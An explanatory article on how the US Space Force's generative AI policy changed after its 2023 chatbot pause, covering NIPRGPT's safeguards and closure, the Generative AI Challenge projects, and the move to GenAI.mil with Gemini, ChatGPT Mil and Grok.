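Seth Whitworth, the cyber and data official, gave the closest thing to an official account of how the pause ended. Whitworth said on 26 February 2025 that the Space Force had worked with the Department of the Air Force and the Pentagon to "re-establish some of those guidelines" in a secure way that "didn't hamper innovation", Air & Space Forces Magazine reported. Whitworth also mentioned "that first memo", which suggests that others followed, but gave no dates.

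Costa had barred only tools that lacked approval, so Guardians could have started using an approved chatbot without anyone lifting the pause. No public document shows the CTIO approving the new chatbot for Guardians, though the department specifically invited them to use it. Most likely, approved tools and department-wide rules gradually replaced the pause, and there was no day when Guardians got the public chatbots back.

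### The department's own chatbot

The new tool was NIPRGPT, an experimental chatbot that the Air Force Research Laboratory developed. It ran on NIPRNet, the military's unclassified network, and was named after it. AFCEA's *Air Force Enables ‘Responsible’ Experimenting With Generative AI* dates the announcement to 10 June 2024. Airmen, Guardians, civilian employees and contractors with a Common Access Card could register at no cost to them or their units. The laboratory said they could ask it questions and get help with correspondence, background papers and computer code.

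Officials expected it to be temporary, calling it an "experimental bridge" that would let people build skills while commercial products went through security checks. The department also wanted to learn how its staff would use such a tool before buying one. Chandra Donelson, then its acting chief data and AI officer, said the department was not committing to "any single model or technology or vendor".

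Leaders also wanted to give troops a secure chatbot so that they would not put sensitive data into unauthorized ones, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force Shutting Down AI Chatbot NIPRGPT*. Chaillan had made much the same argument against the pause.

At Vandenberg Space Force Base in California, the public affairs office encouraged Guardians to sign up for NIPRGPT, though places were limited and some might have to join a waiting list. Second Lieutenant Gabriel Losey, an engineer and programmer there, called it "a great tool to help me stay ahead", Shaw reported in *NIPRGPT*.

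### How NIPRGPT answered the 2023 concerns

The Department of the Air Force described NIPRGPT's safeguards in a security FAQ that it cleared for release in July 2025, thirteen months after the tool's launch. Some of the safeguards may have been added after the launch.

NIPRGPT's data handling differed from ChatGPT's mainly in that prompts stayed on a government system. NIPRGPT had an authority to operate (ATO) and protections for controlled unclassified information (CUI) at Impact Level 5. It encrypted each user's workspace, kept uploaded documents private from other users unless the owner shared them, and logged every interaction for auditing. But everyone who logged in consented to government monitoring, and the government could inspect or seize anything stored there, so Guardians had to assume that military investigators could read their prompts.

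A military "red team", which attacks a system to find its weaknesses, tested both the infrastructure and the models. A security service under the Defense Information Systems Agency (DISA) watched for intrusions.

The department took over procurement and brought models into NIPRGPT under federal acquisition rules, so Guardians did not have to accept an AI company's terms on their own. Users agreed to NIPRGPT's own terms of use and the monitoring notice.

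The FAQ describes LLMs as "assistive tools and not authoritative sources" and leaves users responsible for checking that answers are true. Users also had to watch for data aggregation themselves.

Approval for CUI did not extend to every kind of it. Besides classified material, the department barred:

- personally identifiable information and anything that the Privacy Act protects;
- health information covered by the federal privacy law HIPAA;
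- technical data under export controls, including the rules on arms exports known as ITAR.

Whitworth said Guardians liked the chatbot for everyday tasks such as performance reviews. A review names a person and describes their work, so under the 2025 rules a supervisor would have had to leave the identifying details out of the prompt and add them afterwards. The bar on export-controlled data probably mattered more to the Space Force than to most of the military, because those controls cover much of the technical information about military satellites.

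### Who used it, and for what

More than 80,000 Airmen and Guardians tried NIPRGPT in its first three months, according to laboratory figures reported in *Air Force’s ChatGPT-like AI pilot draws 80K users in initial months* (Albon, 2024). By December 2025, the total had passed 700,000, but that number covers the whole Defense Department and counts everyone who had used the tool at all, not just regular users. Neither figure shows how many were Guardians.

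According to Alexis Bonnell, then the laboratory's chief information officer, most users went beyond simple questions and used retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG. In RAG, the software searches a chosen set of documents for passages relevant to the question and gives them to the model along with the prompt. For example, a Guardian could load a unit's maintenance procedures and ask what to do about a particular fault. The answer would draw on the procedures as well as the model's training, and the Guardian could check it against the original. Costa had forbidden loading such procedures into a public chatbot.

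### The Generative AI Challenge

The Space Force also ran its own experiment, the Generative AI Challenge, which opened on 12 September 2024, almost a year after the memo. It combined eight weeks of lessons with a contest to solve Space Force problems, which ranged from managing battles in space to finding childcare. Kane reports in *Space Force Generative AI Challenge Empowers Guardians Through Education and Collaboration* that it drew more than 350 participants, including people from other services, and held 11 learning sessions. Some sessions assumed no knowledge of AI.

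One of the three finalist teams came from the squadron that controls the launch range at Cape Canaveral, where launches had risen from 19 in 2019 to more than 90 in 2024 without much extra staff. Becker describes the team's two tools in *1ROPS and the Generative AI Challenge*. Kinetic is a chatbot that runs inside a classified system and answers questions about launches from a curated database. No version of the rules would have allowed a public chatbot to do that job. Echo transcribes the voice channels that crews use during a launch and drafts summaries for their logs. Becker and Kane report no figures on how often either tool made mistakes.

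Another project, AskPolaris, began at a Challenge-related boot camp attended by about 50 Guardians. It is meant to help staff at Space Systems Command, the service's acquisition arm, fix common computer problems without waiting for a technician. Students at the University of Central Florida helped build a prototype. According to Sodders in *AskPolaris Project Highlights USSF/Academia Partnerships, GenAI Mission-Focused Solutions*, the tool was still in development in 2025, and the team hoped to begin user trials that November.

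By then the Space Force was planning for wider use. According to Air University, its data and AI plan for fiscal year 2025 called for more AI literacy among Guardians, and Iven, who had become acting head of cyber and data, said the plan would help equip them with "cutting-edge technologies".

### Why NIPRGPT closed

In April 2025 the Army blocked NIPRGPT on its own networks, citing cybersecurity and data governance. Gabriel Chiulli, a technology official at the Army's cloud agency, said the Army wanted guardrails for "doing AI for real" as it moved beyond experiments, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Pentagon Brings ChatGPT into Its Official AI Tool Set*. The block did not apply to Space Force networks, though a Guardian working on an Army computer would presumably have lost access. Some AI companies complained that the Air Force was spending time and money on something they already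 sold.

The Department of the Air Force closed its own chatbot, NIPRGPT, because a Pentagon-wide platform, GenAI.mil, launched on 9 December 2025. The department had planned to retire NIPRGPT during 2026, but it told staff in a December memo that the tool would shut down on the 31st, when a contract ended, and that they should move to GenAI.mil or "other approved systems".

That gave users about three weeks. The department offered no export tool, and neither chat histories nor uploaded files would transfer automatically, according to DefenseScoop's *Air Force sunsetting NIPRGPT generative AI platform by Dec. 31*. Anyone with important material only in NIPRGPT had to copy it out or recreate it. The heaviest users probably had the most to redo, because they had built document collections around their own jobs. According to the memo, GenAI.mil "may not meet every specific need," and more guidance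 on filling the gaps would follow.

### GenAI.mil and the order to use it

GenAI.mil opened with one product, Google's Gemini for Government. The Pentagon certified every tool on the platform for controlled unclassified information (CUI) at Impact Level 5, the same level as NIPRGPT, and offered free training, according to the Department of War's *The War Department Unleashes AI on New GenAI.mil Platform* (2025). (The Trump administration calls the Defense Department the Department of War.) Gemini could check its answers against Google Search. The Pentagon said this "dramatically reduces" the risk of invented answers but gave no measurements.

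The bigger change for Guardians was in what their superiors expected of them. In 2023 they needed permission to use a chatbot at work. A little over two years after Costa's order, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told all personnel to "log in, learn it and incorporate it into your workflows immediately", as quoted by Lopez in *ChatGPT, Grok Added to War Department's AI System Options*.

In late January 2026, the Department of the Air Force formally adopted GenAI.mil as the generative AI platform for both of its services. Air Force Secretary Troy Meink announced that they were "phasing out legacy AI systems", according to Perez of the trade site MeriTalk. The Space Force published its own post about the platform around the same time, according to DefenseScoop's *5 out of 6 military branches have elevated GenAI.mil*. The platform had 1.1 million users across the Pentagon by early February and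 1.7 million by the end of August. The Pentagon has not said how many were Guardians.

### ChatGPT returns, with Grok

Guardians got access to ChatGPT Mil, a military version of ChatGPT, on 31 August 2026, almost three years after the memo. Work on it had begun in February, and in June an OpenAI official still expected to deploy it in early July. A former defense official told Nextgov that preparation was slow partly because DISA had to build a separate environment for the model while the National Security Agency looked for ways that attackers might get in or the model might get out (*The US military gets its own ChatGPT today*, 2026).

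The military version of ChatGPT offers chat, file uploads, projects and custom versions for particular tasks. The Department of War says the tool supports unclassified work, including planning, policy, logistics and administration. It should look familiar to a Guardian who used ChatGPT in 2023, but it is separate from the commercial version.

Accounts differ on when Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's AI company, joined the platform. Collins (2026), in *Air Force Replaces Legacy AI Tools With GenAI.mil*, and Perez both listed it as available on 30 January. Air & Space Forces Magazine wrote in February that the Pentagon had already added it. The confusion probably began when Hegseth said in January that Grok would "go live later this month", according to Lopez in *War Department 'SWAT Team' Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development*.

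The evidence for a 31 August launch is much stronger. The Department of War announced Grok's launch that day, and Nextgov reported the same day that the Pentagon had announced no deployment since signing the agreement in December. *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal* (Vincent, 2026) also reported that officials had expanded the platform beyond Gemini. A few people may have tested Grok earlier, but Guardians in general could not have relied on it.

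They may also have lost access to Anthropic's Claude in the change of platforms. NIPRGPT reportedly used Claude as well as Gemini. The Pentagon had planned to put Claude on GenAI.mil too, but Anthropic wanted contract terms barring its use for mass surveillance of Americans or in lethal autonomous weapons, and the Pentagon insisted on access for any lawful purpose. The Pentagon then declared the company a supply-chain risk. A federal judge ruled the designation illegal in August 2026, but Claude was still not on GenAI.mil when ChatGPT and Grok arrived there at the end of that month.

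### What Guardians still may not use

Other tools besides GenAI.mil are probably approved, although Air & Space Forces Magazine called it the only approved option in February 2026. The December memo on closing NIPRGPT referred to other approved systems, and the Army is keeping some of its older tools. The Space Force had authorized Ask Sage in 2024. No public list shows which of these a Guardian may use now that the department is phasing out older systems.

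The Marine Corps does not allow personally identifiable information, protected health information or classified material even on GenAI.mil, an approved tool, according to MeriTalk. If the Space Force applies the same rule, users will need to take the same care with performance reviews as they did on NIPRGPT.

Public chatbots remain off limits for CUI. A defense official told Nextgov in August 2026 that such information "cannot be on a commercial model". The rule for other government data is less certain, because no public document repeals or renews Costa's wider ban. The closest is the NIPRGPT FAQ, which in 2025 limited users to generative AI authorized for the sensitivity of their data. An ordinary ChatGPT account does not have that authorization.

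It is unclear whether Guardians may enter material already cleared for public release into public chatbots. The Pentagon's 2023 interim guidance allowed it, but Costa's order was stricter. A Guardian who wants help shortening a published press release can avoid this uncertainty by using GenAI.mil.
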